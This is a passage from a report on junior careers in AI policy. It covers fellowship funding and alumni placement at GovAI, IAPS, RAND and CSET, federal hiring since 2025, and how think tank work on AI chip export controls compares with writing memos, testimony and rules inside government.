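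It is hard to tell whether that concentration has fallen. Horizon's largest gifts in 2024 were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings. Both manage donor-advised funds, where donors recommend the gifts but the filings list them under the manager's name, so the money could have come from dozens of new supporters or from two. RAND's old funding relationship continued with a further $2.5 million in May 2025, partly for the training programme, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025).

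Horizon has also become a funder. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The last two run their own placement fellowships. These fellowships give applicants more ways into the field, but some routes that look separate now depend partly on the same money.

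A first employer that officials see as partisan or donor-driven can count against a junior researcher, especially after a change of government. In his letter, Cruz asked RAND to name everyone whose work there had been paid for by another organisation since January 2021, which would include the most junior fellows.

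## Where people go afterwards

Most junior researchers at Washington think tanks leave after two or three years, usually for a junior government job, graduate school or another policy organisation. People on three-month fellowships have to move on much sooner. Organisations report where they go next in very different ways, from a placement rate to a list of well-known employers.

### Why few people stay

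In theory, a research assistant can rise to lead projects and eventually run a programme. The step up to project leader is usually the hardest, because think tanks have few jobs at that level. A small programme funded by project grants needs a well-known expert to attract the money and an assistant to help with the work. A researcher with five years' experience costs much more than the assistant and probably can't raise money as well as the expert can.

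The top jobs rarely open up, and they often go to outsiders. If a programme's director stays for nine years and its four assistants each stay for three, twelve assistants will pass through before the director's job is free, and the think tank may then want a former official or a professor. Think tank staff told 80,000 Hours that it can be hard to rise far without leaving at some point. According to its guide, senior posts usually require a master's degree, a doctorate, or experience as an academic or senior civil servant.

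University careers guides agree, but they add less evidence than independent sources would. Syracuse University's *Think Tanks Field Guide* says juniors commonly leave after two to three years, in a sentence almost identical to one in a guide for schools of international affairs. One probably copied the other, or both copied an older guide. The international affairs guide also lists starting salaries from the mid-$30,000s to the $40,000s, which suggests it is fairly old.

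Recent staff pages and job advertisements only partly fit this account. Counting data analysts, CSET's *Our Team* listed nine senior analysts and four ordinary ones in July 2026, along with seven resident research fellows, the next grade up. So CSET does have mid-level posts, and some people in them started lower down. Tech Policy Press' *Jacob Feldgoise* describes him as a data research analyst, and he is now a senior one. The small number of ordinary analysts may have been temporary, because CSET was hiring several that summer. Staff pages also omit people who have left, so they can't show what share of juniors were promoted.

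GovAI has offered three former Research Scholars longer-term posts as Research Fellows, and one of them, John Halstead, now leads its work on how people might misuse AI. GovAI takes about 15 scholars a year, so this may be roughly one in five. But Halstead already had extensive experience running research teams, so his promotion is weak evidence about a newcomer's chances. GovAI was also able to make these offers because it was growing. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025, and it planned to add another 25–50% in 2026. If that growth stops, the new mid-level posts will fill up and later scholars will find fewer openings.

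RAND also has mid-level posts, but its own junior staff can't easily move into them. In July 2025, RAND advertised for AI policy residents who might go on to lead a team. Applicants with only a bachelor's degree needed five years' experience even for the lowest grade. Someone who joined RAND as a technical policy associate straight after a bachelor's degree and stayed for the maximum of three years would still be two years short. The obvious ways to make up the difference are a job elsewhere or a graduate degree.

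People also start these jobs with more experience than the word "junior" implies. A job-board copy of a 2026 CSET advertisement for research analysts lists a minimum of three years' experience in research and policy analysis, though another version listed two. An analyst who arrives with three years' experience and leaves three years later has six, which is enough for a mid-level job in many places. Leaving may then be the quickest way to get a more senior job, and not necessarily a sign that the analyst failed to win promotion.

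### What the organisations report

GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance one year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary roles or other fields, including AI safety work outside governance.

GovAI doesn't say how many people the 60% figure covers or how it counted alumni it couldn't trace. It wrote the report at the start of 2026, when none of its 81 fellows from 2025 had been out of the program for a full year, so the 60% describes earlier, smaller cohorts. The figure may change now that GovAI trains more than twice as many people. GovAI also apparently counts fellows who start a doctorate on AI regulation as not yet settled, but probably treats returning to an AI governance job they already had as a success.

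GovAI lists employers that its 2025 fellows went on to, including the British government's AI Security Institute, the Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Law and AI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Research Scholars left for the AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Microsoft. GovAI does not say how many people went to each employer.

IAPS has done something more useful for its first fellowship, in 2024. IAPS describes the next step of all twelve fellows, including those without an impressive new job:

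| Next step | Fellows | Where |
|---|---|---|
| New job, or a job to start after finishing a degree | 6 | The Future Society (3), Microsoft, GovAI, AI Futures Project |
| Mainly continued earlier work, study or research | 4 | A US cybersecurity agency, the UN disarmament office, a Princeton doctorate combined with a RAND fellowship, research with an Oxford institute |
| Several smaller roles | 1 | Institute for Progress, New York University and a project with CNAS |
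| Still planning to find a job | 1 | UK AI policy |

Half of the twelve fellows had a new job or a firm plan for one when IAPS recorded their plans, within months of the fellowship. None had moved into a new government job, although one already worked for the American cybersecurity agency as a contractor and another was advising the British government. The adviser, Sumaya Nur Adan, later co-founded a research centre and began a doctorate at Oxford, according to IAPS. The group is too small, and the record too early, to show much about where fellows go in general.

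The three people who joined The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, had all done their fellowship projects with it. The fellowship probably served as a three-month job trial. An applicant who wants a job quickly might therefore care more about whether the host organization is hiring than about how famous the supervisor is.

IAPS tells current applicants that alumni have taken full-time roles in industry, in government and at seven named organisations. It names each organisation once, so the list doesn't show that The Future Society hired a quarter of the first cohort.

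RAND has the most impressive list of destinations. It said in its 2025 advertisement that alumni of its technology centre had gone to the National Security Council, the Defense Department, Congress, the British and American AI safety institutes, the EU AI Office, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. It didn't say how many people went to each or how senior they were. The centre hired residents at three grades, the highest of which paid up to $246,600, so some of these alumni may already have been senior experts when they joined the centre.

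A list of alumni employers can hide a low placement rate because it doesn't show how many alumni found jobs in the field. Suppose a fellowship has 120 alumni and names ten employers, including the White House and a leading AI company. If each employer hired one person, the list accounts for about 8% of alumni. Another 62 people may have good jobs at less famous organisations, which would bring the rate to 60%, or they may all have left the field, which would leave it at 8%.

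A fellowship's list of famous employers that hired its alumni can grow while its placement rate falls. Suppose the rate was 60%, and the fellowship then trains another 60 people. Three join famous employers that weren't on the list, and the other 57 find nothing in the field. The list grows to 13 names, but the placement rate drops to 42%. Applicants can avoid being misled by asking how many people finished in a particular year and how many of them had a full-time job in the field twelve months later.

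### People who do a second fellowship

Some fellows go on to another fellowship. The broadest data on this come from a hand-compiled dataset of 647 current and former fellows from nine AI safety and governance programmes. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards, which implies that 13 did both.

The table covers GovAI, IAPS and four other programmes. MATS trains mainly technical AI safety researchers, and the Talos Network focuses on placing people in jobs.

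| Fellowship | People counted | Did another fellowship | Before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

ERA looks most like an early step, because its fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before. Thirteen people moved directly between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. These counts combine both directions, so they don't show which programme usually comes first.

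The profiles come from LinkedIn and cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. MATS, for example, has reported 446 alumni, about twice as many as the dataset includes from that programme. People who left the field may have removed the fellowship from their profiles, or never added it, which would make the programmes look more successful than they are. People are also less likely to list a less competitive fellowship, so the dataset probably misses some earlier ones. It also includes current fellows, who haven't had time to do a second fellowship, so the share who eventually do one is probably higher than 11%.

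A rough analysis of the same profiles found that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. This is consistent with GovAI's 60%, which counts only longer-term governance roles held a year after the fellowship. The 80% includes all AI safety work, at whatever point someone looked at the profile. The analysis also used data extracted by AI tools and a quick personal judgement about each job, with no formal definition of AI safety work. GovAI's figure is the better guide for someone considering a governance fellowship.

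People disagree about whether repeat fellowships are a waste. The dataset's compiler thought it inefficient for more than 10% of alumni to do another one, since these programmes are supposed to lead directly to a job. Repeat fellows also take places that could go to newcomers, and GovAI rejects more than 99% of applications.

Others see repeat fellowships as a normal part of changing careers. Undergraduates often do several internships, and people don't consider the second one a failure. If a fellowship essentially provides a salary and a mentor while someone changes fields, some people will need three months and others six. Some may return mainly for the money, and a small grant might help them just as much and free up a mentor.

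The second view seems more convincing for someone who moves from a general programme like ERA to a policy project at GovAI, and less so for someone who does two similar projects because nobody has offered them a job. The dataset can't distinguish between the two. It would help to know how many people had a permanent job a year after their second fellowship.

### Following former juniors into government

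Official biographies make it possible to follow a few individuals. Three former CSET research analysts reached responsible government jobs within a few years.

Emily Weinstein worked for a strategic intelligence firm before she joined CSET. She was still a research analyst in March 2021, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Emily Weinstein* (2021), but the commission's *Emily Weinstein* (2022) shows that she was a research fellow by July 2022. She then advised the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, and she now directs the commission's technology team, according to its current staff biography. The commission advises Congress on China, and she had already testified before it as an outside expert, according to CSET's *Emily S. Weinstein*.

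Ryan Fedasiuk had worked at three other policy organisations before CSET, where he rose from research analyst to senior research analyst. From 2022 to 2024 he advised the State Department on relations with China and served as the government's main contact with the Chinese embassy. He is now a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, according to the Federalist Society's *Ryan Fedasiuk*. He therefore got a more senior think tank job by leaving for government first, as the older account of think tank careers would predict.

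Schuyler Moore came to CSET from a defence consulting firm and went on to the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, according to CSET's *Schuyler Moore*. NDIA's *Schuyler Moore* (2023) lists her next jobs as an adviser in the House of Representatives and chief strategy officer of a Navy task force on AI and unmanned systems. In October 2022, U.S. Central Command (2022) hired her as its first chief technology officer. CSET opened in 2019, and according to Central Command she began working for the board that same year. Her time there was therefore short, and it would be a stretch to credit CSET with much of her later career.

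All three seem to have entered the executive branch as fellows rather than through ordinary civil service hiring. CSET's own State Department Fellowship sponsored Fedasiuk's post, according to the CNAS page *Ryan Fedasiuk*. CSET probably did something similar for Weinstein, since it gave her the title "Commerce Department Fellow". Moore was a fellow at the Defense Innovation Board before she became its director of science and technology. Fellowships like these let agencies try people out without creating permanent jobs, and researchers don't have to wait for a vacancy to get government experience.

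These three are easy to find because they went on to public jobs. CSET's page *Micah Musser* describes a former research analyst's work at the centre and before it, but gives no later employer. Someone who left policy to teach or raise children would be even harder to trace, so three successes are weak evidence about the typical analyst.

Think tanks' best-known alumni often never held junior jobs there. Tarun Chhabra was a senior fellow at CSET, coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council and now heads national security policy at Anthropic. He has also written speeches for a defense secretary and run a project at Brookings, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra* (2026). Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show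 how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports criticism of how he hired staff there. Their careers show that CSET had powerful senior staff, some of whom may have helped junior colleagues, but a 24-year-old analyst can't expect to follow the same path.

Some people have already worked in government when they take a junior think tank job. Ryan Claffey worked for the House committee on China and was a fellow at the military's Indo-Pacific Command before he became a research assistant at CNAS, according to CNAS's *Ryan Claffey*. He had also just finished a master's degree at Columbia. If he returns to government, his move would be counted as a CNAS placement in a tally of where alumni go, though he could perhaps have made it without working there.

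### Federal jobs since 2025

Weinstein, Fedasiuk and Moore all entered government before the usual routes began to change in 2025. Early that year, the Trump administration ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had placed people with new graduate degrees in federal agencies for two years. Think tank assistants can no longer leave for a master's degree and then use the programme to get into an agency.

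Elizabeth Linos, who has studied how such fellowships affect later careers, told Harvard Kennedy School that fewer people with skills in policy, data science and cybersecurity would end up in government as a result. Ordinary federal hiring is confusing and can take months, whereas fellows apply once and often get help finding a suitable post. A research assistant whose grant is about to end may not be able to wait that long. Linos also noted that the federal workforce has nearly seven times as many people over 50 as under 30, so the government will need younger staff even if it has no good way to recruit them.

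The administration also cut the federal workforce. That probably hurt junior researchers, because agencies had fewer vacancies, and because experienced officials who had lost their jobs could apply for the same think tank and government posts.

By the summer of 2026 the government was recruiting again. Its human resources agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), told agencies to hire more technology workers and people early in their careers, according to *After Workforce Cuts, Trump Administration Launches New Push* (Michelle, 2026). The guidance set a goal for early-career workers to make up at least 33% of external hires, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026).

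A goal for the share of early-career hires doesn't guarantee more jobs for them. Suppose an agency used to hire 300 outsiders a year, 75 of them early in their careers. If it now hires only 150, it can meet the goal with 50 early-career hires, a third fewer than before.

Much of the new hiring is for people who build software. The largest new scheme, Tech Force, assigns young technology workers to agencies for two years. By November 2026 it had brought in about 500 engineers, roughly half its initial goal (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). Kupor, who directs OPM, said the programme was going really well. The Pentagon started its own campaign for software engineers in July (Terrill, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*, 2026). The same month, the U.S. Digital Corps, an older fellowship for early-career technologists, graduated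 its largest class (Robles, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, 2026).

Tech Force jobs suit a computer scientist who has spent a few months at a think tank learning how policy works. They are of little use to an assistant with a degree in international relations who has written three good reports on chip exports. A CSET analyst who can clean a dataset in Python falls somewhere in between, but analysing contract notices is quite different from building the software an agency runs on. Kupor has suggested separate tracks for particular departments (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). These could eventually make room for other kinds of expertise, but that is speculation.

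Tech Force posts also end after two years. A House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Unless something like it passes, an engineer could go from a fixed-term think tank fellowship to a fixed-term government post and then have to apply for jobs again.

Policy researchers still have other ways into government. Congressional offices do their own hiring, and placement fellowships still pay for people to work in government, though Horizon's junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Think tanks can also lend staff to government, as CSET did with Fedasiuk. In 2025 GovAI seconded more staff to outside institutions than before, including to Britain's technology ministry and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that works on common policy standards. A secondment lets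 a Research Scholar experience government work before giving up the think tank job, although that job still ends after a year. British citizens and others with the right to work in the UK can also apply to the AI Security Institute, where both GovAI fellows and scholars have gone.

### Graduate school

Graduate school is a common next step because senior posts often require a graduate degree and think tank work helps people get one. According to 80,000 Hours, the work gives applicants research experience, publications with established scholars and letters of recommendation from good researchers. After a doctorate, they can become academics or return to a think tank in a more senior post. For someone who already knows they want to be an academic and can get into a good programme, taking a think tank job first mostly delays that career.

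Some people study without leaving their jobs. Roxanne Heston was a research analyst at CSET while taking a master's in security studies at Georgetown, according to FAS's *Roxanne Heston*. Weinstein and Fedasiuk have master's degrees from the same programme, and Moore was studying for one after she left CSET. CSET is part of Georgetown, and its 2026 advertisement for analysts lists tuition assistance as a benefit. An assistant at an independent think tank may have to give up two years' salary for the same qualification, so this benefit could easily be worth more than a few thousand dollars of extra pay.

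Graduate school makes placement rates harder to interpret. A fellow who leaves for a master's degree may return to AI policy two years later in a better job, or may never return. GovAI's one-year rate is too early to show which happened. A rate after three or four years would be more informative, and GovAI may be able to publish one using its new alumni database.

### Jobs at AI companies

Junior researchers also go to AI companies. GovAI and RAND both name Google DeepMind and Anthropic among their alumni's employers, and one of the twelve IAPS fellows went to Microsoft to work on responsible AI. By a rough estimate, 4.5% of alumni in the dataset of nine fellowships, or about 30 people, work at companies building the most advanced systems. This excludes people explicitly on those companies' safety teams, so the full share is higher.

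GovAI lists jobs at AI companies among its graduates' "influential roles in AI governance", and there is a good case for including them. Companies decide which dangers to test for, what results would delay a release and how much to tell the public. GovAI's researchers advise companies on their written policies on these decisions, but a former fellow who works at one may be able to change a policy that an outsider can only comment on. Companies also have information about their own models that a government analyst might wait months to see, or never see.

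Critics worry that the AI companies that hire alumni create many of the risks that AI governance is meant to reduce. An alumnus may end up improving the company's products or lobbying against new rules, and working at a think tank teaches people which officials to lobby. Even a sincere safety researcher may find it hard to criticise an employer in public. Government also loses out, because an analyst who joins Anthropic is no longer available to an agency, and GovAI says that expertise is scarce in the institutions that make decisions about AI, especially government bodies.

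Part of the disagreement is about what fellowships are for. People who want more experts in government will count a company job as a loss, or at best a detour, while those who expect companies to make most of the important decisions over the next few years may value it more than a junior post in an agency. Fellows who join companies can also move into government later, and a regulator might be glad to hire someone who knows how a company really tests its models.

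A former fellow's job matters more than the employer's name. One fellow might test AI models for dangerous abilities while another lobbies against making such tests compulsory, and both would count equally towards a programme's placement rate.

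## What carries over into government work and what has to be learned there

A researcher at a think tank works out what the government should do and explains it to anyone who might listen. If they move to a government office, they may keep working on the same problem, but they now have to get several offices to agree on one course of action and then help carry it out.

Export controls on AI chips are a good example, because think tanks and the government have both published a lot about them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces the controls. Chinese companies can still buy chips smuggled through a third country or rent computing power from a foreign data centre. In November 2026 the government issued a long rule that deals with both problems.

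### The same problem in a think tank and in an agency

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and suggested how to stop the smuggling. Erich Grunewald was a former software engineer working at IAPS, and Tim Fist was an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, which published the report. Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, so they collected news reports, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and built a simulation. For the main smuggling route, they assumed there were probably 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The median result was about 140,000 chips, but the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

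They then recommended six measures: stricter checks by chip companies on their buyers, a duty to notify BIS when chips move or change hands abroad, software that can locate chips, more help from the intelligence agencies, rewards for whistleblowers, and a bigger budget for BIS.

An official working on chip controls deals with the same facts under very different conditions:

| | The CNAS report | Government work on chip controls |
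|---|---|---|
| Reader | Officials, congressional staff, companies, journalists | Often one superior; for a rule, every exporter and its lawyers |
| Length | 29 pages, plus appendices and notes | A page or less for a memo; changes to ten parts of the export regulations for the November 2026 rule |
| Deadline | Mostly up to the authors, CNAS and the funder | Meetings, hearings and legal expiry dates |
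| Approval | Feedback from colleagues, whose agreement the authors don't need | Superiors, lawyers and often several other agencies |
| Information | News, online listings and public data | Also licence applications, company disclosures, inspections abroad and intelligence |
| Legal authority | Can suggest new powers | Has to rely on powers the agency already has |
| Budget | A grant pays for the report, which can recommend spending public money | Has to ask Congress for money and manage with what it gives |
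| Author's name | On the cover | Usually missing; the November rule lists two officials as contacts |

One of the larger changes is that government staff have more information than think tank researchers do. Jacob Feldgoise, co-author of a CSET report on tracking chips, says in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that BIS draws on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own admissions and checks on overseas buyers. Former think tank researchers already know how to weigh patchy evidence, and they will still need to, because smugglers hide from BIS too. But they have to learn what they may repeat, to whom, and how to justify a public decision when the best evidence for it is secret.

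Deadlines are also stricter in government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) does little more than move the end of an earlier rule's suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. A think tank report can usually come out a week late without consequence, but if this notice had been a week late, the earlier rule could have taken effect in the meantime.

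Even this short notice has to cite the law that allows it, state whether it counts as "significant" under a presidential order on regulation, and estimate how long companies spend on the related paperwork (29.7 minutes for one form). It also gives two different publication dates for the original rule, 20 and 30 September 2025, so small errors evidently get past government reviewers as well as think tank reviewers.

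### Writing the memo

Todd Moss, who now runs a think tank on energy poverty, worked at the Center for Global Development before he joined the State Department. He told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that papers with tables of statistical results were the standard tool at the center, but he never saw such a paper in government. Instead, he got a constant stream of summaries, usually a page or less, with the minimum he needed to know, how credible it was and what he could do about it. When he returned to think tanks, he stopped producing that kind of statistics.

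Paul Avey and Michael Desch surveyed senior American national security officials and reported in 2014 that the officials tended to find the most technical kinds of scholarship, such as formal models, the least useful. The survey covered academic research and predates most AI policy, so it is weak evidence of how officials use a CSET dataset. Shaan, the RAND analyst, says decision-makers may also prefer formats such as two-page summaries, slides, videos, podcasts and personal briefings.

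Suppose an official has to turn the proposed duty to notify BIS into a one-page memo for the head of the bureau. The memo might make these points:

- We need to decide whether owners must tell us when they sell or move more than 100 controlled chips abroad.
- We recommend that they should.
- We usually can't trace chips after the first sale. Outside estimates of smuggling into China in 2024 run from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.
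- The State Department expects complaints from Singapore. Our enforcement staff support the idea but have nobody to read the reports.
- We would need a database and four more analysts. The lawyers can finish their review by Friday.

The details about Singapore, staffing and the lawyers are invented, but a superior would ask about things like these. A junior researcher could use the CNAS report to write the decision, the recommendation and the reason. Finding out what the State Department and the lawyers think requires contacts who will take the researcher's calls.

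Choosing the number is hard. Grunewald and Fist write at one point that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, and at another make the much weaker claim that the total more likely than not exceeded 100,000. In October 2023 they had estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, so their later median was about 11 times higher. A report has room to explain all this, but in a memo the official may have one sentence, and her boss may repeat the number to Congress without the qualification.

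### Speaking for the government

Officials also need talking points and testimony, which their staff usually draft. Junior researchers who have prepared a director for an interview will find much of this work familiar, though the speaker now represents an administration.

In July 2026 BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for money. He testified that penalties for export violations were "anemic" before the Trump administration and that officials had been rubber-stamping licences (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Grunewald and Fist also thought enforcement was weak, but they blamed a budget that had fallen in real terms over seven years, which includes part of Trump's first term. They note that BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei. One large penalty doesn't prove Kessler wrong, but a think tank reviewer would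 probably have asked him to mention it. Someone drafting testimony has to make the case their boss wants while keeping every sentence defensible, and people who dislike doing that should probably find out before they join.

Think tank arguments can appear in testimony almost unchanged. According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines. Grunewald and Fist had made the same argument ten months earlier, calculating that penalties on 2,100 smuggled H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, could cover a $122 million increase in BIS's budget, which implies about $58,000 per chip. Lutnick's staff may have read their report, but any enforcement agency asking for money could have thought of the argument itself.

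Government writers also have to use the administration's vocabulary, while researchers at CSET can keep writing "AI". The November 2026 rule replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout to comply with a presidential order.

### Getting other offices to agree

A think tank author decides which reviewers' comments to accept, but in government some reviewers can stop the document. According to *Export Controls* (2024), a report from GAO, Congress's audit agency, BIS develops and enforces its chip rules with offices from six other departments: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury.

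If a draft rule required sellers to report chip sales above a threshold of 100 chips, the Justice Department might ask for definitions that would let it prove violations in court. The State Department might want exemptions for allies, and the Defense Department might want a lower threshold. A drafter who accepts every request could end up with a rule that nobody can enforce. She has to work out which objections are serious, which come from one stubborn lawyer, and what each office would accept in return for dropping its objection.

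The real decision-maker can also change. Grunewald and Fist sensibly addressed most of their regulatory proposals to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export control system. But the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A think tank analyst who spent that summer getting to know people at BIS may therefore have been briefing the wrong agency. This kind of process knowledge doesn't appear on organisation charts and can go out of date in months.

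GAO has found that poor information-sharing and limited consultation compromise the licence reviews that BIS conducts with Defense, Energy and State, so a newcomer who assumes that colleagues in another department have seen the same file will sometimes be wrong.

### Writing the rule

A think tank report can reasonably recommend "closing the cloud loophole", but many decisions remain after someone accepts that recommendation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) shows what some of them are. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires a licence to sell these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and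 Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, goes through the details. The drafters had to decide at least the following:

- How much computing power is "significant"? They chose 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 H100s.
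- What if a company spreads its work over several sites? The limit applies to data centres that share resources as a single system.
- What if a data centre finds a Chinese customer after it has bought the chips? The control covers later changes of use.
- What about data centres that already serve Chinese companies? They have 90 days to get a licence.
- What about chips already on their way? Some shipments get 30 days' grace.
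- Which uses are harmless? The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

Each answer affects somebody's business, and a mistake may lead to a lawsuit. The law firm Morrison Foerster already calls some of the government's assertions about past arrangements "significant but contestable".

Unlike most think tank authors, Grunewald and Fist drafted rule text for their proposal. They modelled it on an existing requirement for thermal imaging cameras, as a government drafter probably would have. Their text defines changes of location and ownership, and specifies who must report and what they must report. Drafting it was excellent practice for government work, though the text has flaws that a government lawyer would catch.

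For example, an owner has to report when more than 100 items move or change hands in any three-month period. Reports are due by the end of the month after each transfer. If a company ships 60 items abroad on 5 January and another 60 on 5 March, the second shipment takes it over the limit, but the report on the first was due at the end of February, when the company had no reason to think it had to report. The draft also names only one export category, 4A090, which covers computers and components containing advanced chips. The chips themselves have a separate category, 3A090, and the November rule names both. The omission may have been deliberate, but a lawyer defending a smuggler would notice it.

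An agency's legal authority can determine how an entire rule is designed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that BIS could restrict foreign data centres by attaching conditions to licences for the chips they buy, but historically hadn't used this power. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a bill before Congress, IAPS points out that under opinions BIS issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency couldn't control cloud services themselves. IAPS therefore wants Congress to give BIS that power.

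The November rule largely avoids the problem by controlling the chips instead of the rental. It probably does much less about Chinese companies that rent chips in data centres inside the United States, since those chips never leave the country. A junior researcher who recommends a rule should be able to identify the legal power that would authorise it, while the agency's lawyers work out how broadly the agency can risk interpreting that power.

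### Carrying it out

Think tank experience helps least with enforcement plans. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* summarises the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget request for $450 million and 1,077 positions. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers who can assess licence applications and serve as technical witnesses.

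Grunewald and Fist recommended a larger budget too, but they didn't have to decide where the agents would work or what to drop if Congress paid for only half of them. They say BIS could carry out their reporting proposal without extra money, since companies would email spreadsheets. Yet they write that BIS has little spare capacity to collect evidence of smuggling. Someone would have to build the database, chase missing reports and investigate suspicious ones, and an official would have to name that person and say what other work they would stop doing.

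The CSET report on tracking chips is closer to enforcement planning. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of methods for checking where a chip is. They thought only two met their standards for being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: sending an inspector, and "pinging", which estimates a chip's location from the time a signal takes to reach trusted servers and return. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios with different assumptions, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pinging, although Tavenner reports that the team still sees inspections as a useful supplement.

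An official could use this simulation directly when deciding how to divide a budget. But she couldn't learn from it whether Malaysia will let inspectors in, or what to do when 400 chips stop responding.

Across the five kinds of document, a typical junior researcher's preparation looks roughly like this:

| Document | What a junior researcher has usually practised | What is usually new |
|---|---|---|
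| One-page memo | Summarising evidence and recommending an option | Knowing what other offices will accept |
| Talking points and testimony | Preparing a senior colleague for questions | Speaking for an administration |
| Comments from other offices | Answering reviewers | Negotiating with reviewers who can block the document |
| Rule text | Occasionally, drafting model text for a report | Closing gaps, writing exceptions and relying on existing law |
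| Enforcement plan | Sometimes, estimating costs and benefits | Dividing real staff and money, and answering for the results |

### The case for starting at a think tank

People in government have very little time to learn a subject. A former official in the State Department's policy planning office recalled that nobody learned anything once in government, and that they relied on what they had known when they arrived. Matt Borman, a former senior export control official at Commerce, joked that his staff spent 100% of their time on Russia, another 100% on China and a third 100% on everything else. Staff with that workload are unlikely to spend weeks counting advertisements for smuggled chips, whereas Grunewald and Fist wrote two reports on chip smuggling in under two years.

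Moss doubts that deep expertise is what officials lack. He works on nuclear power but says he knows nothing about nuclear engineering. When he needs to know how someone could turn reactor fuel into a weapon, he asks an expert. He thinks someone who arrives as the world's expert is unlikely to change policy, because they don't know the surrounding politics and won't see a messy compromise as success.

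This is a fair warning, but it comes from someone with decades of contacts. A 25-year-old in her first week doesn't yet know whom to ask, or whether the answer makes sense. Moss also thinks people need a baseline of knowledge about their field. In a technical area that baseline can be high, since an official who doesn't know how fast an H100 is can't tell whether 12 million units is a strict limit or a generous one. BIS's request for 38 engineers suggests that it wants some expertise on its own staff, and that some of the knowledge it needs comes from engineering rather than a think tank.

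The second argument for think tanks is that everyday skills such as note-taking and briefing carry over, though this depends heavily on the think tank job. Moss had worked at a think tank whose main product was of no use to him at the State Department. A fellow who spends three months on a journal article may have the same experience, while a CNAS assistant who has drafted 20 briefing notes for a demanding director probably won't.

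People who favour think tanks also say that junior government jobs are narrower. A new congressional aide may spend much of the day answering letters from constituents, while a research assistant meets people from Congress, the agencies and industry and can find out which kind of work suits them. The political scientist Dan Drezner couldn't recall ever knowing more than his think tank colleagues about the bureaucratic details of an issue. This is some evidence that think tanks teach process knowledge, but he was comparing think tank staff with academics, and the relevant comparison is with junior officials.

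Narrow jobs can also teach a lot. A junior licensing officer may see only one type of application, but she sees hundreds of real ones, including how companies describe their customers and which cases the Defense Department disputes. Think tank jobs can be narrow too, and a junior researcher can spend a year merging datasets.

### The case for starting inside government

Moss's first day at the State Department is good evidence that some of the work has to be learned in government. His boss, Jendayi Frazer, grabbed his forearm and told him to remember that the enemy was in the building. Moss had come from a think tank and had no idea what she meant. He learned that most of the job was getting different parts of the State Department, and then different parts of the government, to agree. He compares it to a poker game in which people use their influence to advance or stop a policy.

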